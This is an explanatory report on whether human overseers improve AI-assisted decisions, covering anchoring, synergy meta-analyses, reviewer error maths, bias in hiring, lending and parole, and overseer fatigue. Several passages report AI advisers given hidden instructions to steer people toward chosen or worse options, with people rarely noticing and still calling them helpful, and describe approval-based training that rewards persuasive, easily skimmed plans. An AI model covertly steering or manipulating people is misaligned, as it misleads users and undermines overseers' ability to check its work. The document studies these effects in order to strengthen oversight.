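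The explanations made the task more demanding. They also anchored people's judgement to the model's, making people more inclined to agree with it. Anchoring is a particular problem in training, because the model then learns from labels it has influenced. People's responses also depended on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The same explanation might therefore help an expert to correct a model but lead a novice to repeat its mistakes.

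### Recommending an answer or making people think first

Changing when people see the AI's answer, or whether they see it at all, can limit anchoring. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this approach, which they call cognitive forcing, with 199 people. Their designs made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary suggestions and explanations. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so ratings were a poor guide, as they were with the plates of food. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

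Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, went further and tested an interface with no recommendation. They argue that the usual measures, accuracy and reliance, can miss a change in how much evidence people want before they say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates the two things that produce a person's errors. Let H be the share of real cases that a person catches and F their false positive rate. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. Then

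sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. A lower threshold means that the person needs less evidence to flag somebody. Here are two invented loan officers who each judge 100 borrowers who defaulted and 100 who repaid:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters caught | 60 | 77 |
| Good payers wrongly flagged | 23 | 40 |
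| Right decisions out of 200 | 137 | 137 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Officers A and B are equally accurate and equally good at telling borrowers who would repay from those who wouldn't, but B turns away 17 more people who would have repaid. If an interface led A to make the same decisions as B, a manager who looked only at accuracy would see no change.

Benk and Miller had 290 people in the UK judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with misleading words mixed in. Participants did ten rounds with feedback and ten without. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

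Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but thresholds did. The threshold was lower than in the group without AI by 0.19 for people given a recommendation alone, 0.21 for those given a recommendation and exploration tools, and 0.34 for those given a recommendation and an explanation. The 0.09 difference for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation was not significant. In the groups that saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation, the threshold also fell between the first ten rounds and the last ten.

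The drop of 0.34 stands out from those for the other designs, but with standard errors of 0.06, the drops of 0.19 and 0.09 are not clearly different from each other. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task did not have different thresholds. But the participants were members of the public, and knowing something about word puzzles is very different from having twenty years of experience in lending.

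A lower threshold is not always worse. People in this experiment were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so recommendations moved them towards a more balanced standard. A hospital might welcome such a shift in cancer screening, where a missed case can be fatal. But nobody chose the shift, which is a problem if the aim is to keep people in control. A bank's committee may spend months deciding how many good payers it is willing to refuse in order to catch one more defaulter, and the layout of a screen could then change that trade-off without anyone noticing. The bank could at least check for this by recording false positives and false negatives separately, with and without the recommendation.

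Letting people work without a recommendation also takes longer. Participants who explored the evidence for themselves averaged 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. That is about 74 decisions an hour instead of 125. An officer who sees the model's recommendation could therefore review many more loans in the same hours, but by a standard of evidence further from their own.

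## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

A bank that gives its loan officers a model can compare their decisions with the ones they made before or with the ones the model would make alone. Suppose the officers are right about 70% of applicants alone, the model about 86%, and officers who use the model about 80%. The model has improved the officers' accuracy by ten percentage points, but the bank would make fewer mistakes if it used the model alone. Researchers would call this augmentation, which means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone, but not synergy, which requires the pair to perform better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

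The right comparison depends on what the bank could do instead. If the law or bank policy requires a person to decide, the alternative is an unaided officer, so the relevant measure is augmentation. If the bank is free to let the model decide alone, performance would justify keeping the officer only if there were synergy.

### Two reviews of the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and creative quality, so the researchers converted each result to a common unit, Hedges' g:

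g = J × (mean score with AI − mean score of the baseline) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and J, a number slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, had already analysed 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The table gives both sets of averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

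| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

A g of 0.53 is a substantial gain. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But both analyses found augmentation and no synergy on average, and they share almost no experiments. Their intervals overlap, so the figures don't show that people combine less well with generative AI than with earlier AI.

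There is much less evidence on synergy than on augmentation. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results moved the average from −0.35 to −0.20. The baseline is also slightly too high, because luck probably contributes to the higher of two measured scores, as it does to the best score among many candidate models. The augmentation figure may also be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

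Results also varied widely. Chance accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the augmentation results and 6% in the synergy results, and the rest comes from differences between the experiments. A bank therefore can't use either average to predict what will happen in its own lending department.

AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had an agent built on a different company's model check another 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no wrong figures among the extracted results, but finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in nearly one paper in ten. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check and want larger, independent ones.

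### Which combinations did better

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One team tested both situations with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would make synergy hardest to achieve where the AI is strongest.

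In the 2026 analysis, augmentation was larger when the AI was better than people. This would happen even if people only copied the AI's answers. Augmentation and synergy were both greater when people and AI divided the work. At a bank, for example, the model might estimate the risk of default while the officer checks whether the applicant's documents are genuine, instead of both making the whole decision.

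Explanations from the AI were associated with greater augmentation but not with clearly greater synergy. This fits the finding that explanations make people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Relying more on an AI that performs better than they do helps people improve, but doesn't help them surpass it. In 2024, though, explanations had made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy. All these comparisons are exploratory. Experiments that divided the work may also have had easier tasks or better-trained participants, and the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

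The effect of explanations may depend on whether people find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only 10 in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where people saw explanations without this feedback, synergy was clearly negative (−0.31). Where they had both, it was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. According to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), it is also unclear whether the result applies to generative AI.

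If feedback matters, lending is a hard case, because defaults can take years to appear and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank could let officers practise on past loans with known outcomes.

### A study that reports synergy

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reached a more positive conclusion. They used data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Their main result is that AI raised performance by 16 to 24 percentage points compared with people working alone, which is augmentation in the terms used here.

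Their data nevertheless pass the stricter test. People alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, and the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 39% correctly alone. People working with Llama scored 16 points higher than people alone, and because people alone did better than the model alone, that gain is also synergy. People working with GPT-4o also did better than the 71% it scored alone.

Copying can't explain all of this, because people improved even on questions that their model usually got wrong by itself. Some participants gave a provisional answer before consulting the AI, so we can see what they did when they and the model tended to disagree. Schemmer and colleagues measure how often people switch to the AI's right answers and how often they keep their own right answers. These two rates add up to 1 on average for anyone who switches or keeps regardless of who is right. The sum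 was 1.47 for these participants, and would be 1.2 for the loan officer who scored 80% and 40%.

Conversation may be part of the reason, because people can question a chatbot's steps or ask it to show its working, which they can't do with a bare recommendation. People who did well alone also did not always do well with AI. The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34, so a bank that chose its best unaided officers to work with a model might be choosing the wrong people.

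This is one dataset of exam-style questions with two models from 2024, so it can't overturn an average over many experiments, but it does show that synergy is possible even when the AI is the stronger partner. A model's own score may also be a poor measure of its usefulness. The 32-point gap between the two models shrank to about six points once people were using them. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), who collected the data, likewise found in *ChatBench* that a model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people would be with it.

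### When a reviewer improves on the AI

In many workplaces the AI decides first and a person reviews the result. Three numbers determine whether the review raises accuracy: the AI's accuracy, a; the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, c; and the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns, f. The AI is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases, so the reviewer adds (1 − a)c to accuracy and takes away af. Therefore

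accuracy after review = a + (1 − a)c − af,

and review helps only if (1 − a)c > af.

Suppose a bank's model decides 10,000 applications with 95% accuracy, and an officer then corrects 40% of its errors but overturns 3% of its right decisions. The officer corrects 200 of the 500 errors but overturns 285 of the 9,500 right decisions. Accuracy falls to 94.15%, even though the officer is more than 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

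Dividing both sides of the condition by f(1 − a) gives c/f > a/(1 − a), so the bar rises steeply as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy | c must be more than this many times f | c needed if f is 3% | f must stay below this if c is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12% | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 27% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 57% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | impossible | 0.4% |

With a 99% accurate model, an officer who overturns 3% of right decisions lowers overall accuracy even if they catch every error. Leaving right decisions alone matters more here than catching errors. With a 95% accurate model, an officer who fixes only 5% of the errors but overturns just one right decision in a thousand raises accuracy by about 0.16 points.

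The bank could also change which cases the officer sees. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applications are borderline and contain 400 of the model's 500 errors. If the first officer, with the same c and f, reviews only these, they fix 160 errors and overturn 48 correct decisions, and accuracy rises to 96.12%. Reviewing the other 8,000 as well would fix only 40 more errors but overturn another 237 correct decisions. This assumes the officer is as good at borderline cases as at easy ones, which the bank would need to test.

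#### Reviewers in an experiment

Riedl and Weidmann also re-analysed an experiment that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. In it, 1,621 people judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Most first saw an AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation, but couldn't discuss them with it. The reported accuracies imply these values for c and f:

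| Task | AI alone | Errors fixed (c) | Right answers overturned (f) | People with AI | Review stops helping above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | 70% | 5% | 91% | 94% |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 73% | 8% | 89% | 90% |
| Admission test | 65% | 44% | 17% | 69% | 72% |

People improved on the AI in all three tasks, although the gain on the admission test might not hold with different questions. The last column gives the AI accuracy at which the benefit would disappear if c and f stayed the same, which they probably wouldn't. The errors that remain in a better model may be harder to spot, which would lower c, and people who trust it more may overturn fewer of its answers, which would lower both c and f.

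Seeing an AI's answer can make people worse at catching its mistakes. On the book reviews that the AI got wrong, people were right about 81% of the time alone but only 70% after seeing its answer. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes a similar result from researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, who asked 416 people to check an AI's answers. People caught 36.7% of the mistakes alone and 20.6% with help from an AI assistant. Their overall accuracy barely changed, because the assistant made them better at recognising right answers.

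Agreement between a person and an AI can also mislead if both rely on the same evidence. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) reports MIT research on when AI assistance improves a team's accuracy and when it does harm. One danger is that people don't realise the AI's advice repeats what they already know. If a loan officer and a model both predict a default because of the same missed payment, the officer may become more certain without having learned anything.

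### What these measurements leave out

Advocates of human-centred AI can reply that all of this concerns performance. Daish, Roach and Dix argue in *Enhancing Fairness, Justice and Accuracy of Hybrid Human-AI Decisions* that researchers who look for "complementary performance" usually mean accuracy, and that pursuing it could make decisions less fair. They would have the human decision-maker judge fairness, while the AI makes recommendations and warns of possible injustice.

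The reply is right about what the averages can establish. To enter the 2026 analysis, an experiment had to measure performance on a task, but not whether the results were fair or whether the people affected accepted them. The same loss of overall accuracy can come with quite different effects on fairness. Suppose an officer reviews a model's decisions on two equally large groups of applicants and fixes 40% of the errors in each. If the model is 95% accurate for both groups, and the officer overturns 1% of correct decisions in group A but 5% in group B, accuracy rises to 96.1% for A and falls to 92.3% for B. If instead the model is 97% accurate for A and 93% for B, and the officer overturns 3% of correct decisions in both, the gap narrows from 4 points to 2.3, almost entirely because decisions get worse for group A. Overall accuracy falls by 0.85 points in both cases.

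Some mistakes also matter more than others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that even where AI is more accurate on average, people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. In the first example, where the officer fixed 200 errors and introduced 285, review would be worthwhile if the errors fixed were, on average, at least 43% more harmful than those introduced. The bank would have to find out whether they were.

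But anyone who makes this reply can no longer defend human review simply by saying that people and AI decide better together than apart. They have to show that people make decisions fairer or more legitimate. Daish and colleagues offer a position and some possible designs, but no experiment. They also define fairness as a person's own response to the moral quality of the rules, which leaves open why the officer's response should count for more than the applicant's. And if, for the sake of fairness, the bank in the first example keeps an officer who lowers accuracy, it will make 85 more wrong decisions in every 10,000, and some of those will be refusals of people who would have repaid.

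## Do human overseers catch errors and unfair decisions?

An officer who reviews a lending model can correct it only where there is, in principle, a right decision. Many of the decisions that organisations most want a person to make have no clear right answer. An analyst studying whether a bank's loans help small firms, for example, has to choose whether to measure sales or profits and which firms to compare. Competent analysts could defend different choices, and those choices may determine whether the loans appear to help. Counting errors can't show whether the analyst made the choices or accepted what the software proposed.

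### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. It summarises a randomised trial that got round the lack of right answers by making the agent's preferences random. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to advise a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms and wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they faced:

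| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar spent |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position. The analysts didn't know about any of this.

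On the first four decisions, analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if their agent favoured it than if their agent favoured the alternative. This is equivalent to following the agent 86% of the time ((100 + 72) / 2), where 50% would mean that its leaning made no difference. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect.

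More than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager who read these justifications would have found little sign that the agent had played a part. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they had been paying some attention. They may also have known that the agent influenced them, because people asked to justify a method normally give the reasons for it, wherever they first heard them.

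An agent's influence on people's choices also makes it harder to measure who is in charge. Anthropic has estimated that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in coding sessions with its agent, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The estimate relies on a classifier that attributes each decision to the person or the agent. The classifier could attribute a decision to the person even if the agent had persuaded them to make it.

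The agent's leaning had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. It moved the recommendation by 17 points, and a difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if the leaning had no effect. But in an exploratory analysis, the leanings on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and the earlier decisions helped to determine whether the estimate reached it. An overseer who checks only the final recommendation may therefore miss the decisions that shaped it.

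Some analysts chose to work without AI, and IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. Because the analysts chose for themselves, some of the difference may come from who they were, but 49 points is a large gap. If a bank banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence, their analyses might be more independent but also more likely to have serious flaws.

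The trial has other limits. It covered one task, and the agent had instructions to push for an option, whereas an ordinary agent might push less firmly. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Both options were also defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake.

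The harm could come from many people following the same agent. If ten banks each ask an analyst the same question, and analysts are evenly divided on it, the chance that at least eight of the ten give the same answer is about 11%. If all ten analysts use an agent with the same leaning and follow it 86% of the time, the chance is about 85%. A regulator might take this agreement as strong evidence when it mostly reflects one model's leaning.

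### Following too much, and following unevenly

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Strictly speaking, Anthropic's trial didn't measure this, because no evidence showed that either option was wrong. Having people decide before they see the machine's answer can limit anchoring, but the analysts who had already taken a side often gave it up.

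Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's stereotypes or preferences. Suppose a lending model wrongly flags 100 good payers as bad risks in each of two groups, A and B. An officer with pure automation bias would refuse all 200. Another officer, who more readily believes that members of A are bad risks, overrules the model for 10 people in A and 40 in B. This review reduces the errors in both groups but introduces a disparity, because wrongly flagged applicants in A are now 50% more likely to be refused than those in B (90 refusals against 60). An overall override rate wouldn't reveal this disparity.

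*Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), describes a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. People who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted whether defendants would reoffend more accurately than people who didn't, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm. The recommendations reduced false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but their effects differed by race for high-risk defendants, which shows that an average improvement can hide unequal effects.

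Later experiments used chatbots, which can argue for their advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI about ordinary choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. The researchers designed one option in each choice to be best, but some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse one. These advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight, and at least three-quarters of the people they advised still called them helpful.

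Anthropic's researchers suggest showing people both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people and GPT-4, a 2023 model that answered about 75% of the questions correctly. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. When a model is right three times out of four, losing three points of accuracy on its right answers cancels a gain of nine points on its wrong ones. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

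### Overseers of hiring, lending and parole

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest tests of whether overseers prevent discrimination, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could keep or return money they had been lent. These people became the applicants for imaginary jobs and loans, and the researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

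In 2023, researchers asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone and others had advice from one of the models. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose did well. The researchers told them whether relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the marks each applicant gained or lost for being a man or a woman.

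People followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without a model, they tended to favour women. With the fair model they no longer did, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality.

The professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more with it than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to favour the applicants they preferred. But people's stated preferences influenced their choices just as much when they had no AI. The overseers seem to have added the model's bias to their own, which reduces the overall bias only when the two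 favour different applicants.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, they said they represented their employer and would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they rarely learned how their decisions had turned out; a bank could give its officers both the guidance and the feedback.

#### Recruiters who search for themselves

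A study of real recruiters found more favourable results. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has a database of over 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, its recruiters have received a list of AI-recommended candidates before starting their own search, and they can use or ignore the list. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They measured fairness by comparing the rates at which qualified women and qualified men made it onto a list.

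By this measure, recruiters who searched on their own produced fairer lists than the AI did. Recruiters who first looked through the AI's list and then searched produced the fairest lists. More deliberation was also associated with fairer results.

Two features of Jobindex may explain why these recruiters did better than the professionals in the Commission's experiment. It hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so recruiters can't act on gender directly, although a CV may hint at it. Recruiters can also look for candidates the AI missed, which someone choosing between two given applicants can't do. But the recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, partly based on the vacancy's industry and how hard it seemed to fill, so easier vacancies or more careful recruiters could explain some of the difference. Jobindex also doesn't know who got the jobs, so the result covers only which candidates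 recruiters looked at and contacted.

#### Warning people that the AI may be biased

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried to make overseers fairer by showing them a chart of how biased an AI was and against which ethnic group. They asked 48 members of the US public to grant or deny parole using profiles from adapted COMPAS data. Each participant judged 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and the chart. The AI was simulated and was right half the time.

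The gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates averaged 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. The gap between men and women shrank similarly. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions significantly fairer.

The number of cases could explain this without any change in bias. A participant who judges only four Black and four white candidates will often show a large gap in accuracy between the two groups, because a single mistake moves the accuracy for one group by 25 points. These participants were right 60% of the time. At that accuracy, someone with no bias would show an average gap of about 27 points with 8 cases, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. The reported gaps are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the different numbers of cases wouldn't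 matter significantly, but only an experiment with equal numbers could settle whether they did.

Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and people agreed with the AI 57% of the time with the chart and 59% without it. The share of denials that were correct reportedly rose from 45% to 63%, but the 45% seems inconsistent with the overall accuracy. Half of the candidates went on to reoffend, and in such a group anyone who is right more than half the time overall must also be right in more than half of their denials. The 45% is an average over participants, some of whom probably denied parole to very few people. People also found the system harder to use with the chart.

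### What judges do with a risk score

Judges have more experience than these participants and far more at stake. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score, judges received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, in only some cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but that the rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly between cases with and without recommendations. The lack of a significant difference held across race and gender. The trial covered 1,891 cases, so a transformative effect is unlikely.

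A judge might have reached many of the same decisions without the tool, so the 70% does not show how many decisions the tool changed. Anthropic's researchers solved this problem with a coin flip. Further analysis of the same trial suggests that following the tool more closely would have done harm. Its recommendations had a higher false positive rate than the judges' own decisions and would have imposed cash bail more often than necessary.

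Results outside randomised trials are a little more encouraging. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending where courts used risk assessments. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the researchers rated the evidence as weak.

Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges and found that a minority outperformed the algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them. The researchers then collected case-report details that the algorithm didn't use. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a defendant will offend or fail to appear. This suggests that both groups used extra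 information but the better judges chose more relevant details, an explanation that is promising but tentative because the study included so few judges.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence that judges rely too heavily on these tools. Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003, and the tool's influence fell over time. Fears of automation bias among lawyers may therefore be misplaced, at least when a score is one document among many. The same may not be true of an AI agent that does most of the work, as Claude Code did for the analysts.

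### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on when the machine fails. Designers still rely on that operator to handle rare and difficult cases, and routine monitoring is poor preparation for them. For example, a loan officer who is out of practice may have to decide the applications that a model can't handle, which will probably be unusual ones.

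Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", especially when people oversee AI agents. An agent produces plans, commands, documents and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Its users have to approve its actions, often dozens of times, while trying to get a job done, and they gradually stop reading the requests. People who delegate the work also get less practice at it, and beginners may never learn it, so they have less skill to draw on when they check what the agent does.

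They also connect oversight to training. Developers use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. A tired overseer approves whatever looks fluent and confident, so training on those approvals rewards fluent, confident plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer even less careful. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with approval as the proxy for properly checked work.

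The strength of the evidence varies between these steps, but lapses of attention are well documented. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when given a better one, apparently because the better AI let them "fall asleep at the wheel". *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) studied 20 professionals who did a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but they finished less. Expertise helped in this test because there were invalid solutions to recognise, but it gave no reliable protection in Anthropic's trial, where neither option was invalid.

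It is harder to show that overseers lose skills over the years. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on deskilling, people's own reports of mental fatigue, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. But people may misjudge their own decline, and brain activity during essay writing is only distantly related to the ability to spot a bad loan. Much of this work concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people who check its output. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to measure overseers' unaided skill at intervals and compare it with that of similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

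#### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat an overseer's attention as scarce. Developers could have people record their own view before they see the agent's, limit what the agent may do without approval, and group related actions so that someone can review them together. Software could check whatever needs no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the output is approved, and drop productivity targets that punish careful checking.

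Employers could also measure how well oversight works. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, reviewers may have stopped reading. A more direct method is to plant known errors. Suppose a bank hides 20 wrong estimates among an officer's cases and the officer catches 8. The best guess is that the officer catches 40% of such errors, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to perform well on the measure instead of the job. An officer who expects planted errors might start rejecting good estimates to be safe, so the bank would also have to count how many good estimates the officer rejects.

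Planting errors to test human overseers works only where an answer is clearly wrong. For judgement calls, a bank could randomly vary which of two defensible methods the agent recommends and measure how often its analysts' choices change with the recommendation. It would have to tell the analysts that it sometimes does this, or it would be deceiving the people it asks to be vigilant.

#### Objections

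Mitchell and colleagues question whether users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn about them. There is some evidence of adaptation, though. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. This could be a sensible shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, but counting interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupt at the right moments.

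Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations help only people with the energy and knowledge to use them, and can make people trust a wrong answer more. Better logs also don't help someone who is tired in the sixth hour of a shift.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with human values. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that organisations need oversight now. They add that developers often align models by training them on people's approval. If poor oversight corrupts that approval, alignment can't replace oversight, because alignment depends on oversight. This argument is weaker for training methods that don't use human approval, which they say developers increasingly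 prefer, but with those methods human feedback no longer corrects the model either.

### When overseers helped, did nothing or did harm

Overseers helped most clearly when they knew something relevant that the AI didn't, and could act on it. The better judges had details from the case file, and Jobindex's recruiters could search the database themselves. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-analysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On questions of fact, people did worse when they talked to the model for longer. Their success may have come largely from answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That works well in a quiz, but it doesn't involve catching the model's mistakes, and it helps less as models learn more of what people know.

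Overseers may have made little difference in the trial with the Public Safety Assessment because they often overrode the advice but judged no better when they did so than when they followed it. The same may be true of the professionals who earned no more with a model's advice than without it. An auditor could take such overrides as evidence of independent judgement, but would have to check their outcomes, as well as their number, to find out whether they had helped.

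Overseers did harm either by passing on a model's bias, even after a warning, as in the Commission's experiment, or by departing unfairly from its advice. In Virginia, judges who departed from the risk assessment tended to be more lenient depending on a defendant's age, marital status or employment, but gave Black defendants longer sentences. The researchers could not rule out every other explanation. The pattern appeared only in a comparison of sentences with recommendations across many judges, so a judge looking back over a week of cases would be unlikely to see it.

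## What does the law ask of human oversight?

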